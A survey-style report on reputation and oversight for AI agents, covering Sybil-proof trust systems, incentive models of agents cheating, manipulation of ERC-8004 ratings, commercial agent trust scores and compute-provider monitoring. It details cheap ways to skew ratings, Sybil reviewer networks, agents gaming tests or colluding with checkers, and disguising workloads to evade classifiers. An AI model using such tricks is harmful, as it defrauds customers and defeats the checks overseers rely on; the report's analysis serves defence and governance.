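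Under EigenTrust, agents also gain nothing by whitewashing, which means returning under a new identity to escape a bad reputation, because newcomers start with no trust. The drawback is that the system trusts an honest newcomer no more than a known cheat.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70% of the computers were working together against it. But Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that it did poorly against an attack that used two kinds of malicious participant. One group might, for example, do honest work and use the trust it earns to vouch for the other.

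### Why someone has to be trusted from the start

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied *symmetric* reputation systems, which score agents using only the pattern of ratings. If two agents swapped places in that pattern, they would swap scores too. A system that starts from chosen agents isn't symmetric, because it gives those agents special treatment.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) credits Cheng and Friedman with proving that symmetric reputation systems can't withstand Sybil attacks, because an attacker can copy the whole network. Suppose a market has 100 agents and an attacker creates 100 Sybils that rate one another in exactly the same pattern. The copy of the top agent is in the same position as the original, so a symmetric system has to give both the same score, and the attacker then owns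 an agent tied for first place.

*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric reputation system can always protect its rankings, even if an attacker can add only one Sybil.

A reputation system can protect better if it starts from trusted agents. One method, *max-flow*, treats trust like water flowing through pipes from a starting agent. C can create any number of Sybils, but none can receive more trust than the pipes into C can carry. C might still overtake a rival by withdrawing its own praise, which lowers the rival's score. Another method, PathRank, ranks agents by their shortest path of trust from the starting agent. Loiseau lists it as secure against both tricks, since a Sybil is always farther from the starting agent than its creator is.

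Even then, an attacker may profit from having many identities. Stannat and colleagues note that a thousand Sybils with modest scores can together obtain far more than their owner could with one. If a modest score is enough to get a $50 job, for example, the owner could take a thousand such jobs and do none of them. Stannat and colleagues therefore judge a system by the total trust an attacker gains. Unlike Loiseau, however, they also classify max-flow as protecting rankings.

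All these methods depend on who chooses the starting agents. A dishonest starting agent can pass trust to its accomplices. If the starting agents all belong to established companies, a new operator needs one of those companies to trust it before it has a track record, much as a small operator today has to get onto a verifier's list.

Traupman suggests detecting Sybils and discounting their ratings. Sybils can praise one another without limit but may have few dealings with anyone else, so a tight cluster of agents with few outside links is suspicious. An attacker can add outside links by buying cheap services from honest agents, though this costs money.

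### What is different about AI agents?

Software makes it easier to cheat under a false name. An owner can program an agent to register a new name, rebuild its record and obtain reviews from other agents. A new name could then cost little more than the registration fee.

A good record is worth more to a dishonest agent if many copies can share it. A plumber with excellent reviews can cheat only one customer at a time, but an agent can run as 1,000 copies under one name and cheat 1,000 customers before the first review appears. In the earlier example, the agent would gain $4 on each job and lose only one name, so the name would have to cost over $4,400 to deter cheating.

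Reputation deters misconduct only if someone weighs the immediate gain from it against the loss of future business. An agent's operator might do this, but an agent that books the wrong flight or falls for a prompt injection isn't choosing between present and future profit. A bad record can still warn customers about the agent and give its operator a reason to fix the problem.

That warning is less useful if the operator can change an agent's model without changing its name. An operator might earn a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one to save money. The good record would last until enough customers noticed the difference. An ID that lists each change of model would help if the operator reported the changes honestly.

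#### When agents write the reviews

If agents hire other agents, they may also review them. A market could pay reviewers for agreeing with one another, but Loiseau explains why this would encourage lying. In his example, half of all products are good and half are bad. Customers have a good experience with 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. After a bad experience, a customer should still expect about a 54% chance that the next customer will report a good one, so the unhappy customer is more likely to be paid for reporting a good experience too.

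A method called *peer prediction* avoids this problem by comparing each report with another reviewer's. The market uses each report to predict the other reviewer's experience, and pays more when the prediction is closer to what that reviewer reported. Honest reporting is then the best choice if everyone else is honest.

But reviewers also have no reason to change if they all report good experiences, or all report bad ones. Loiseau considers these outcomes less likely. They may be more likely among agents that share a model or an owner, since such agents could reach the same strategy without negotiating.

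#### Easy work as a route to harder work

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes two candidate agents for checking the security of a program that handles $10 million. The first has fixed bugs in 500 programs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests. The second has fixed bugs in only 50, but it has also done 30 security checks with an 85% success rate, as judged by human experts. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, although its record is little evidence of how well it does security work.

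Chishti and colleagues propose separate records for different kinds of work, with more weight on results that someone has checked thoroughly. This would favour the second agent, but 30 jobs is a small sample, and that agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. They have not tested their system. They warn that agents might learn to pass known tests without being able to do the work, or conspire with the people who check it, so they suggest generating new tests and assigning checkers at random.

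Reputation matters less when the customer can check the work before paying. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that a computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so the customer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research is much harder to check. The paper also recommends stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

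### When a better record makes cheating more tempting

An agent that cheats on a $5 job may lose more in future business than it gains. But a good record also attracts larger jobs, where the agent could gain more by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* examines which effect is stronger.

In the paper's model, an agent's record consists of an average score and the amount of evidence behind it. Customers give the agent more business as its score rises or the evidence grows. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money customers have entrusted to it. An agent that steals pays to re-enter the market and starts again with a poor record.

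The table uses the paper's baseline numbers, scaled so that a top agent handles $1,000 per period. An agent can earn a 6% fee on the money it handles or steal 70% of it. Re-entering under a new identity costs $50, and that identity attracts only $10 of business per period. A dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. For simplicity, the records change so slowly that each agent's business stays the same unless it steals. The last two columns add a deposit equal to 10% of the business, which the agent forfeits if it steals. Tying up this money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period.

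| Business per period | Honest, no deposit | Theft, no deposit | Honest, with deposit | Theft, with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $240 | $235 | $228 | $195 |
| $500 | $300 | $305 | $285 | $255 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | $570 | $555 |

When an honest agent handles $1,000 per period, it earns $60 per period, which is worth $600 in total. An agent that steals takes $700, pays $50 to return and can expect about $5 from future business. Without a deposit, the agent stays honest until it handles about $446 per period. Above that amount, theft pays more than honesty, and the gap grows as the agent's record improves.

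The result depends heavily on how much the owner values the future. If a dollar next period is worth 95 cents to the owner today, the honest agent's fees are worth $1,200 and it has no reason to steal. With these numbers, extra business makes theft more tempting only if a dollar next period is worth less than about 91 cents. In the paper's simulations, temptation also no longer rose steadily with reputation when agents gained and lost reputation faster.

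In the model, whether an agent has reason to cheat also depends on how the market treats it afterwards. Under some rules, a thief does better by keeping its old name than by starting again. For example, if an agent with 500 five-star reviews steals from one customer, who gives it one star, its average falls only to 4.99. In the paper's simulations, agents generally had reason to cheat in fewer situations if they had to start from scratch than if they kept part of their old record. A market should therefore make serious misconduct count for much more than one bad review.

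A good record can also make an honest agent less careful. The paper proves that, if agents never steal, those with higher scores put in less effort because they have less to gain from improving their scores. For an AI agent, less effort could mean using a cheaper model. Agents put in more effort when there is more evidence behind their scores, because a better score then attracts more business.

The paper warns about incentives but does not estimate how many agents will steal, because it uses no data from real markets. It also assumes that theft always damages the agent's record, and an agent that might escape notice would have even more reason to steal.

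### Whose record should it be?

A market can attach the record to a single agent instance, to the operator or to the principal.

| Record belongs to | What it helps with | How someone could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Stopping one faulty or hijacked agent | Start a new session |
| Operator | Judging how well a company builds and supervises its agents | Set up a new company and win back its customers |
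| Principal | Holding a customer responsible whichever agent they use | Open another account, or borrow someone else's identity |

A record attached only to one instance of an agent does little to deter the agent's owner, who can easily start a new session. The same is true of an identifier controlled by a key that anyone can replace. *Tempting the Agent* notes that the blockchain standard ERC-8004 gives an agent this kind of identity.

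An operator usually has more to lose. If Larder changed its name to escape bad reviews, it would have to win back its customers, its place on verifiers' lists and its registration with payment companies. An operator's record also covers all its agents, including those it has just started.

An operator's record does little to deter any one customer from cheating, because one customer hardly affects it. If Dev is the only one of Larder's 10,000 customers who cheats, Larder's record stays almost spotless, and Dev shares the small loss with everyone else. Larder therefore needs its own way to deter Dev, such as closing his account. A person who runs an agent at home may have no operator's record to rely on.

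A record attached to the principal tracks Dev's conduct directly, but Larder's mistakes may also count against him. If Larder's software orders forty pairs of boots instead of one, the shop should hold that against Larder.

For most purchases, the operator's record seems the best starting point, because it also protects the customer's privacy. A shop that worries about repeat offenders could also ask for a lasting pseudonym.

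Attaching the record to a company still doesn't help if the company is about to close. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem in their model by assuming that players don't know when they will leave. A real operator may know that this month is its last, and then it has no future business to protect.

### Deposits, entry fees and limits for newcomers

An **entry fee** is the simplest way to make new names expensive, because nobody has to decide who cheated. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat can keep out everyone else. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would have to exceed about 111 to stop the rich players from cheating, but a poor player could expect to earn only 10 in total. Similarly, a fee that a hobbyist could afford might not deter a large operator.

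A **deposit** costs honest agents less than an entry fee because they get it back. Suppose an honest newcomer in the first example wants to do only three jobs, which are worth $2.71 today. A $4.45 entry fee would keep it out. With a $4.45 deposit, returned one period after the last job, the delay would cost it only about $1.21. The deposit would also deter cheating on the last job, which the entry fee wouldn't do because the owner has already paid it and won't need another name.

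Someone has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. Many people on the internet distrusted central authorities, so Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees. A dishonest customer could also threaten to make a false complaint unless the agent refunds the payment.

A deposit of about $80 would be just enough to keep the top agent honest in the example from *Tempting the Agent*. A larger deposit would tie up more of the agent's money and, according to the paper, reduce the effort honest agents put into their work. The paper suggests paying interest on deposits to lower their cost to honest agents.

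A **limit on newcomers** reduces what they can steal. Chishti and colleagues suggest giving new agents test jobs or a restricted environment, where mistakes can do little damage, but don't say how strict the limits should be. Limits don't require newcomers to put up cash, but they delay honest ones and don't stop an agent that behaves well until it gets a large job. A market could deter such an agent by requiring a deposit once the possible gain from cheating exceeds the value of the agent's future business.

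An owner can also get around limits on newcomers by creating many agents, known as Sybils. If each new agent can take $50 of work, 1,000 of them can take $50,000. The market could charge a small fee or deposit for each agent, or apply one limit to all agents owned by the same person or company. A combined limit costs honest owners less, but it requires a credential that an owner can't easily obtain many times.

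## What do today's reputation records for agents show?

People and programs have posted more than half a million public ratings of AI agents under ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on *blockchains*. A blockchain is a shared database, copied across many computers, where anyone can add a record for a small fee and nobody can delete one unnoticed. Companies that protect websites from bots also keep records of agents' conduct, but outsiders can't read most of them.

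### How ERC-8004 works

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public lists, called *registries*, to help agents from different companies decide whether to deal with one another. The first two went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains, although the standard was still formally a draft in July, according to 0G Labs (2026).

The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and an owner. An entry can link to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services. Owners can sell their entries, and the ratings transfer with the entry, so a buyer could run a different program under the old record.

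The **reputation registry** holds the ratings. Each is a number with up to two labels that show what it measures. In SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, 87 under "starred" means 87 out of 100, while 560 could mean a response time of 560 milliseconds or revenue of $560, depending on the label. The reviewer can link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can reply to a rating.

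The **validation registry** is for independent checks. A validator might repeat an agent's work, for example, and record whether the result was right. Nobody had launched this registry on the main blockchains by May 2026.

Any blockchain address can rate an agent, except those of its owner and anyone the owner has authorised to manage it. An address is like an account, and anyone can create as many as they like. The first draft required an agent to authorise each client to rate it when it accepted a task. A later draft on Ethereum's website warned that this would only partly prevent fake ratings. An owner could still authorise their own spare addresses. The version now in use dropped the requirement.

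### Most entries have no working agent behind them

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
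| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median fee to post a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The second row is only a rough guide to how many agents worked, because Xiong and colleagues checked whether the file listed a service, not whether the service did what it promised. They may also have missed working agents whose files were in the wrong format. A quarter of the agents on Base had such files.

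Many entries were mass-produced. The same description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" appeared on 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum appeared within eight hours and that ten owners held just over half of them. Of the 2,144 agents that linked to a registration file, only 72 linked to one that could be read. Bulk registration can be innocent, though. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses.

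A rating doesn't show that an agent exists. On Base, 41% of rated agents had no link to a registration file, so it is unclear what their reviewers had tried.

OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that by 9 June, about 95% of the agents registered on Ethereum had never received a rating from a client, and that agents rarely rated one another. OB-David thinks Ethereum's relatively high fees may explain part of this, and agents may also do business that isn't recorded on the blockchain.

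### How to change a score for less than a cent

An agent's average score may be meaningless because reviewers use the same label in different ways. On Ethereum, half of the ratings labelled "review" fell between 4 and 86, with a median of 4, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, all 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" were zero, which probably meant "no" rather than a very bad score.

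The averages are also easy to manipulate. The registry accepts numbers of up to 39 digits, and its built-in summary takes a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of v moves the average to any target t, where

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

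Capping ratings at 100 prevents this trick but still leaves scores cheap to raise. The number of perfect ratings needed is

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t), rounded up

An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four new perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about a cent on Base. The typical agent needed only one perfect rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. Using the median instead of the average would help more, because an attacker would have to supply about half of an agent's ratings to control the median.

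Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a fake rating with what agents had earned. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received 70 cents, 259 times the fee for one rating. A cheat could gain more or less than an agent has earned, but the comparison shows that the fee is too low to deter fake ratings even in a market this small.

### Who wrote the ratings?

An owner can't rate their own agent directly but can easily do so from a second address. A new address has no money, so someone has to send it some before it can pay its first fee. To look for owners' second addresses, Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment to each reviewer, then the first payment to whoever had sent it, and so on, including across blockchains. If several reviewers' money led back to the same address, they flagged those reviewers as suspected Sybils.

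| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers with the same source of money may still be different people. Two strangers who buy their first coins from the same exchange could both receive them from the exchange's address. The shares in the table may therefore be too high.

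The reviewers' behaviour makes innocent explanations less likely in the largest groups. On BSC, one address funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. These reviewers wrote about three-quarters of all ratings on BSC, so the result for that blockchain depends heavily on them. On Base, someone funded 80 reviewers through a *smart contract*, a program stored on the blockchain. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 reviewers never used their address again.

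Some of this activity doesn't look like owners promoting their own agents. When Xiong and colleagues removed the suspect ratings on BSC, the scores of agents that still had ratings rose by a median of 9 points. Reviewers who give thousands of 70s might be testing software or trying to make a new market look busy. On Base, suspect ratings went to nearly every kind of agent, including those with no registration file.

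Ethereum's records give more reason to suspect self-promotion. Among rated agents with a valid file and a service, the ones a customer would be most likely to hire, 81% had ratings from flagged reviewers. Where these agents also had ratings from other reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered their scores by a median of 16 points.

The ratings that remain may not be genuine. On all three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents commonly use there. The few ratings with a proof of payment were no more reliable, because nobody checks the proofs. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of those ratings, the same share as for ratings without evidence.

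### A second count in September

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counts agent registrations and ratings on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. The 530,266 registrations came from 321,100 addresses. The 505,567 ratings came from only 21,872 addresses, 7% of the number that registered agents. One address wrote every rating on the Gnosis blockchain.

That 7% is weaker evidence of manipulation than the money trail. Most customers of any business never write a review, and specialist monitors are expected to test many agents under SATI and publish the results. A monitor that checks 1,000 agents every week would soon write more ratings than all their customers, and its ratings might be the most useful. The designers of ERC-8004 expected users to choose which reviewers to trust and ignore the rest. But a shop new to the market has no easy way to choose, because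 the services meant to rate the reviewers don't exist yet, according to Xiong and colleagues.

In the three and a half months between the May and September counts, BSC's registrations more than tripled, but its ratings rose only from 29,444 to 29,626. Ordinary customers would probably have kept writing reviews as the market grew, so it looks more as if a few automated reviewers had finished posting.

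On Base, ratings rose from about 123,000 to about 460,000, but payments through the one service that Shen and colleagues could measure there fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. This fall makes it harder to attribute the extra ratings to extra business. It doesn't show that trade collapsed, because agents can also receive payments in other ways.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry set a fixed scale for each label, use the median rating, limit each reviewer's influence and accept only ratings backed by a real transaction. On Base, a single reviewer had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times. They also suggest treating reviewers funded from the same source as one reviewer, but this would reduce the influence of honest customers who happen to use the same exchange. They haven't built or tested these changes.

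Requiring a real payment would make fake ratings more expensive, but an owner can pay their own agent from another address and get most of the money back. Shen and colleagues found similar circulation on 4 December 2025, when a payment of $9,997 was split in half repeatedly as each recipient passed the money on. At least 42% of the $103,687 in payments that day was the same money counted more than once. Nobody had linked these payments to ratings, but the same method could produce a convincing list of paying customers.

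None of these studies tested whether agents behave better when others can see their records. They also don't show whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

### Scores from security companies

Security companies rely mainly on the traffic they see, so an operator can't raise its score with fake reviews. DataDome's *Agent Trust Score* describes a number from 0 to 100 that the company calculates for each agent and updates continuously. It combines three things:

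- how securely the agent identifies itself, for example with a signature;
- what share of its activity is legitimate rather than fraudulent, both on the customer's own site and on other sites that DataDome protects;
- the agent's reputation, which DataDome elsewhere defines as how established and relevant to business its operator is.

Because of the third part, a small, honest operator may score lower than a famous one that behaves the same way. The second part could also make a bad customer like Dev hard to spot among Larder's many honest ones.

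Cloudflare uses a pass-or-fail test. To be "Verified", a bot or agent has to identify itself honestly and avoid abuse, which includes keeping its request rate reasonable and following a site's instructions to bots. Cloudflare acknowledges in *Verified bots* that a site may trust an operator without trusting all its users. The company is experimenting with passing on information about the user, so that a site can apply its rules to whoever is ultimately responsible.

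Google built its system on reCAPTCHA, its long-running service for telling people from bots. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, explains that a site can admit or block visitors based on their risk score, the type of automation and the agent's identity. If an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the site can use a QR code to ask for a person to step in. According to Google Cloud, the risk score comes from many models, some of which measure the reputation of the devices or connections that Google can see.

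### Google's proposal for reports between sites and operators

A low score may protect a shop from Larder's agents, but it doesn't tell Larder what went wrong. Google's reCAPTCHA team proposed a remedy in its July 2025 presentation to the IETF. It would work roughly like this if Dev used Larder's agent to test stolen card numbers at a shoe shop:

1. Larder's requests identify Larder and carry a pseudonym for Dev, so the shop's security service can keep a separate record of his visits without knowing his name.
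2. The service notices the stolen cards and lowers the reputation of Dev's pseudonym. Larder's own reputation also suffers.
3. The service reports the bad visits to Larder.
4. Larder looks up the pseudonym and stops Dev, which protects its reputation and every other shop he might have tried.

The presentation argues that both sides would have a reason to share information, because bad users harm the operator as well as the site. It also calls for reports to go the other way, from agents to security services. It suggests *hierarchical* reputation as a possible later feature. If Larder let other companies build agents on its platform, each company would have its own record beneath Larder's.

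Google presented the idea in slides, without a message format or rules for handling false reports. A rival could falsely accuse Larder's customers of fraud, or a shop could report every visitor who returned a pair of boots. The IETF's working group left reputation out of its charter, and its agenda for July 2026 had no item on abuse reports. As part of Trusted Agent Delegation, Cloudflare has since proposed requiring operators to act on such reports.

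Google Cloud's *Monitor agent traffic* describes a dashboard that shows site owners how many sessions came from verified agents and how many from suspected ones, which is part of what the slides asked for. The guide doesn't mention any way to report back to an operator.

### How often are the scores wrong?

DataDome's *Bot Protection Solution Brief* (2026) advertises a false-positive rate below 0.01%. At that rate, the airline in the earlier example would wrongly flag about one of its 9,800 human visitors instead of 196. The figure is DataDome's own and covers its bot detection in general, not its trust scores for agents. Google reports that its system reduced account takeovers by an average of 51%. That may benefit sites, but it doesn't show how many honest agents the system turned away.

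A better test of a trust score would compare agents' scores in one month with their behavior in the next. If agents that scored 90 caused as much fraud as those that scored 60, the score would be useless for deciding which agents to admit. None of the three companies appears to have published such a test. Outsiders can't easily run one, because they would need both the scores and the traffic. By contrast, researchers could find the suspect ratings in ERC-8004 because all its records were public.

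Operators have only limited ways to challenge a decision. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) reports that Cloudflare has let operators see the status, reasons and history of their applications to its directory since 28 August 2026. Before that, they had to email the support team. DataDome has an online portal where operators can ask it to verify an agent and add it to its catalogue. Google's announcement and dashboard guide describe no appeals process.

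Sites can treat the same listed agent differently. DataDome calculates a separate score for each of its customers, so Larder could have a score of 85 at one shop and 40 at another. To challenge the 40, Larder would need to know which visits had counted against it. The reports Google proposed could provide this information if they identified particular visits. Larder could then check its logs and either stop the user responsible or show that the shop had made a mistake.

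## What can a compute provider see of the agents it hosts?

Even when an agent has no ID or trust score, its compute provider has a customer account, a way to bill the customer and a record of what the customer used. How much this information reveals about the agent depends on which part of it the provider hosts.

### One agent, two hosts

The two parts of an agent need different computers. A large language model usually runs on *accelerators*, expensive chips that do huge numbers of calculations at once. The program that calls the model, opens web pages and clicks buttons does little calculation, so it can run on a cheap rented server or a laptop. The two machines may belong to different companies and be on different continents.

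In their work on tracing agents, Chocron and colleagues assume this split, with the program running on computers the operator controls. Other arrangements are possible.

| Agent | Where its program runs | Where its model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Larder's shopping agent | A small server that Larder rents | The model provider's accelerators, which may be rented from a cloud company |
| A coding agent on a developer's laptop | The laptop | The model provider's accelerators |
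| A downloaded model in the cloud | A rented machine | Rented accelerators |
| A downloaded model at home | The owner's computer | The owner's computer |

If an agent's model and program both run on the user's own computer, there is no compute provider to ask about the agent. A compute provider runs the coding agent's model but not its program.

Most proposals for oversight by compute providers concern accelerators, because the proposals grew out of worries about *training*, or building a model from data. An agent mainly does *inference*, or running a finished model. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues, covers both, but only for customers who use enough accelerators to build or run the most advanced models. It also leaves out services that sell access to a ready-made model. Larder would go unnoticed for both reasons, because it rents one small server and buys its model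 calls from another company.

### What the bill shows

The next table applies the split to Larder, on the assumption that its model provider rents accelerators from a cloud company.

| Information | Host of Larder's program | Host of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account and payment | Larder's | The model provider's, not Larder's |
| Hardware and hours | One small server, running all month | Thousands of accelerators, running all month |
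| Power and chip activity | Low, like an ordinary web program's | High, for all the model provider's customers together |
| Network traffic | Amount, times and destinations, including the model provider and various shops | Amount and times, mostly to and from the model provider's own systems |
| Available only by looking inside | The program, customers' instructions, the pages it reads, any passwords | The text of each call, the answers and the model itself |

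Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers already collect customer and billing details, power use and the amount of traffic between machines. Some also record how busy each accelerator is. Providers don't normally inspect a customer's code or data.

Some of these records are easier to fake than others. A customer can give a false name or address, but can hardly hide how many machines they rented or for how long. They could disguise a program by changing how it uses the chips, though it would probably run more slowly.

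The list of destinations is probably the best clue for Larder's agent. The host could see the server contact api.anthropic.com, for example, as McCanna did when recording Claude Code's traffic. A customer-service chatbot might contact the same address, but it would have less reason to visit dozens of unrelated shops. The host could reasonably guess that the server runs a shopping agent, but it couldn't tell whether the agent was buying boots or testing stolen card numbers.

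The model's host has less information. Its accelerators process calls from many operators at once, so it can't distinguish Larder's agent from others by power use or billing. To find Larder, an investigator would have to go to the model provider.

### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks check customers and report suspicious payments. They describe four roles for providers, and the last column lists what each could add for agents.

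| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility, as judged in 2024 | Possible use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, but not against expert, persistent attackers | Fewer stolen models for people to run without an operator |
| Record keeper | Keep information about customers and what they use | High | A customer to start from after an incident |
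| Verifier | Check who customers are, what kind of work they run and how much computing it takes | Likely for very large jobs, but not for details of the code or data | Notice of very large deployments |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | High for whole accounts | A way to stop an agent |

A record keeper only has to store information, while a verifier has to use it to check customers' claims. For example, if a customer says it is training several small models, a verifier would check whether its usage looks more like training one large model.

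Compute providers can probably help most with tracing agents by keeping records, because this doesn't depend on the agent being large. An investigator with an IP address and a time can ask the provider which customer had that server. Identifying the customer may be only a first step, as it would have been in July, when OpenAI's agents used a Modal customer's service as a relay.

The verifier's role suits agent monitoring less well. Heim and colleagues deliberately exclude the vast majority of customers from checks, to protect their privacy and limit the burden on business. That makes sense for a rule about the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to train. But an agent can do harm from a cheap server, and its owner would be among the customers excluded from checks.

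Some compute providers also have a conflict of interest. Google runs its own agents on its own computers, and other AI companies have close financial ties to the cloud companies that host them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and so want outsiders to scrutinise these arrangements more closely.

### How much computing does an agent need?

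Heim and colleagues use the term *compute accounting* for estimates of how much calculation a customer's machines have done. The simplest version needs only billing data and an assumption about how hard the chips worked:

operations = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it actually reaches. Suppose a customer rents eight accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs a downloaded model on them at 40% utilisation for 30 days:

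8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The customer's total is about 12,000 times smaller. A developer would need about 32,000 of the same accelerators to reach the threshold in 90 days.

Eight accelerators can still run many agents. By a common rule of thumb, a language model does about two operations per *parameter* (one of the numbers set in training) for each *token*, or fragment of a word, that it reads or writes. A model with 20 billion parameters would therefore need about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations for a task of 500,000 tokens, and the month's computing would cover about 400,000 such tasks. Real systems would manage fewer, because chips are often idle until data arrives while a model writes, but even a tenth of that capacity would cover 40,000 tasks.

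Rules written for training do not cover these agents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the revoked US order, the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is in force, and Britain's voluntary code. All three concern the computing used to train a model, and none sets any duties for inference. A much lower threshold that also applied to inference could cover the eight accelerators, but it would also cover many small companies and university laboratories.

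Providers can improve on the billing estimate by measuring chip activity, for example through the chips' built-in counters or power use. Both methods give only an upper limit on the computing used by any one job, because the same month's total could have gone into one training run, several small ones or running a model that answers the public's questions.

A customer can also divide the work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. For training, Heim and colleagues suggest watching how fast a customer computes as well as how much, since a very high speed is suspicious even if the customer soon moves elsewhere. This wouldn't help much with agents. Machines that train a model together usually have to exchange a lot of data, but 10,000 agents on separate tasks don't need to be connected, so ten providers could each host 1,000 of them.

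### Asking large customers for proof

Chan and colleagues propose a narrower plan in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Compute providers would look for very large deployments of agents that have no operator, and ask whoever runs them for proof of visibility measures, such as agent identifiers or activity logs.

The plan focuses on large deployments because someone with many agents can do more harm, and because that much computing is easy to notice. Such a person also has a reason to rent machines, since cloud companies can usually run them more cheaply at that scale. The plan requires less of providers than full verification would, because the customer monitors the agents and the provider only checks that this happens.

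But the provider first has to tell whether a large deployment consists of agents, and Chan and colleagues don't explain how. A company with a chatbot used by millions of people also keeps its accelerators busy day and night. As the example of the eight accelerators shows, a customer could also run thousands of agents without being one of the provider's larger customers.

A provider could ask customers what they are doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses two related checks that US authorities could introduce within about a year. In one, the seller compares a customer's declared use with its line of business. In the other, an auditor examines how much computing capacity a cloud company has given each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of the first as low and the second as medium.

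They designed these checks for export controls, but both could support Chan and colleagues' plan. Neither check would show what the agents were doing, but a provider might ask why a small florist says it needs 500 accelerators for customer service, and an auditor might find a large customer that the provider had failed to report.

### Telling one kind of work from another

*Workload classification* means working out what kind of job a customer is running from signs such as power use, without reading the code. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. Researchers had trained it on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on accelerators.

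Heim and colleagues doubted that the classifier would do as well in a commercial data centre. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) added that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

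Rahman and Tajdari reported such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which shows what a job is about. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

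Over five rounds, they then disguised training in 20 ways and improved the classifier in response. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on disguises that were new to it. It did worst on those designed with knowledge of how it worked, which it detected between 43% and 87% of the time. Training is difficult to hide because it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens.

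Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer can't tamper with the readings, because the provider controls the underlying machine. A company that owns its chips could send a regulator false readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job.

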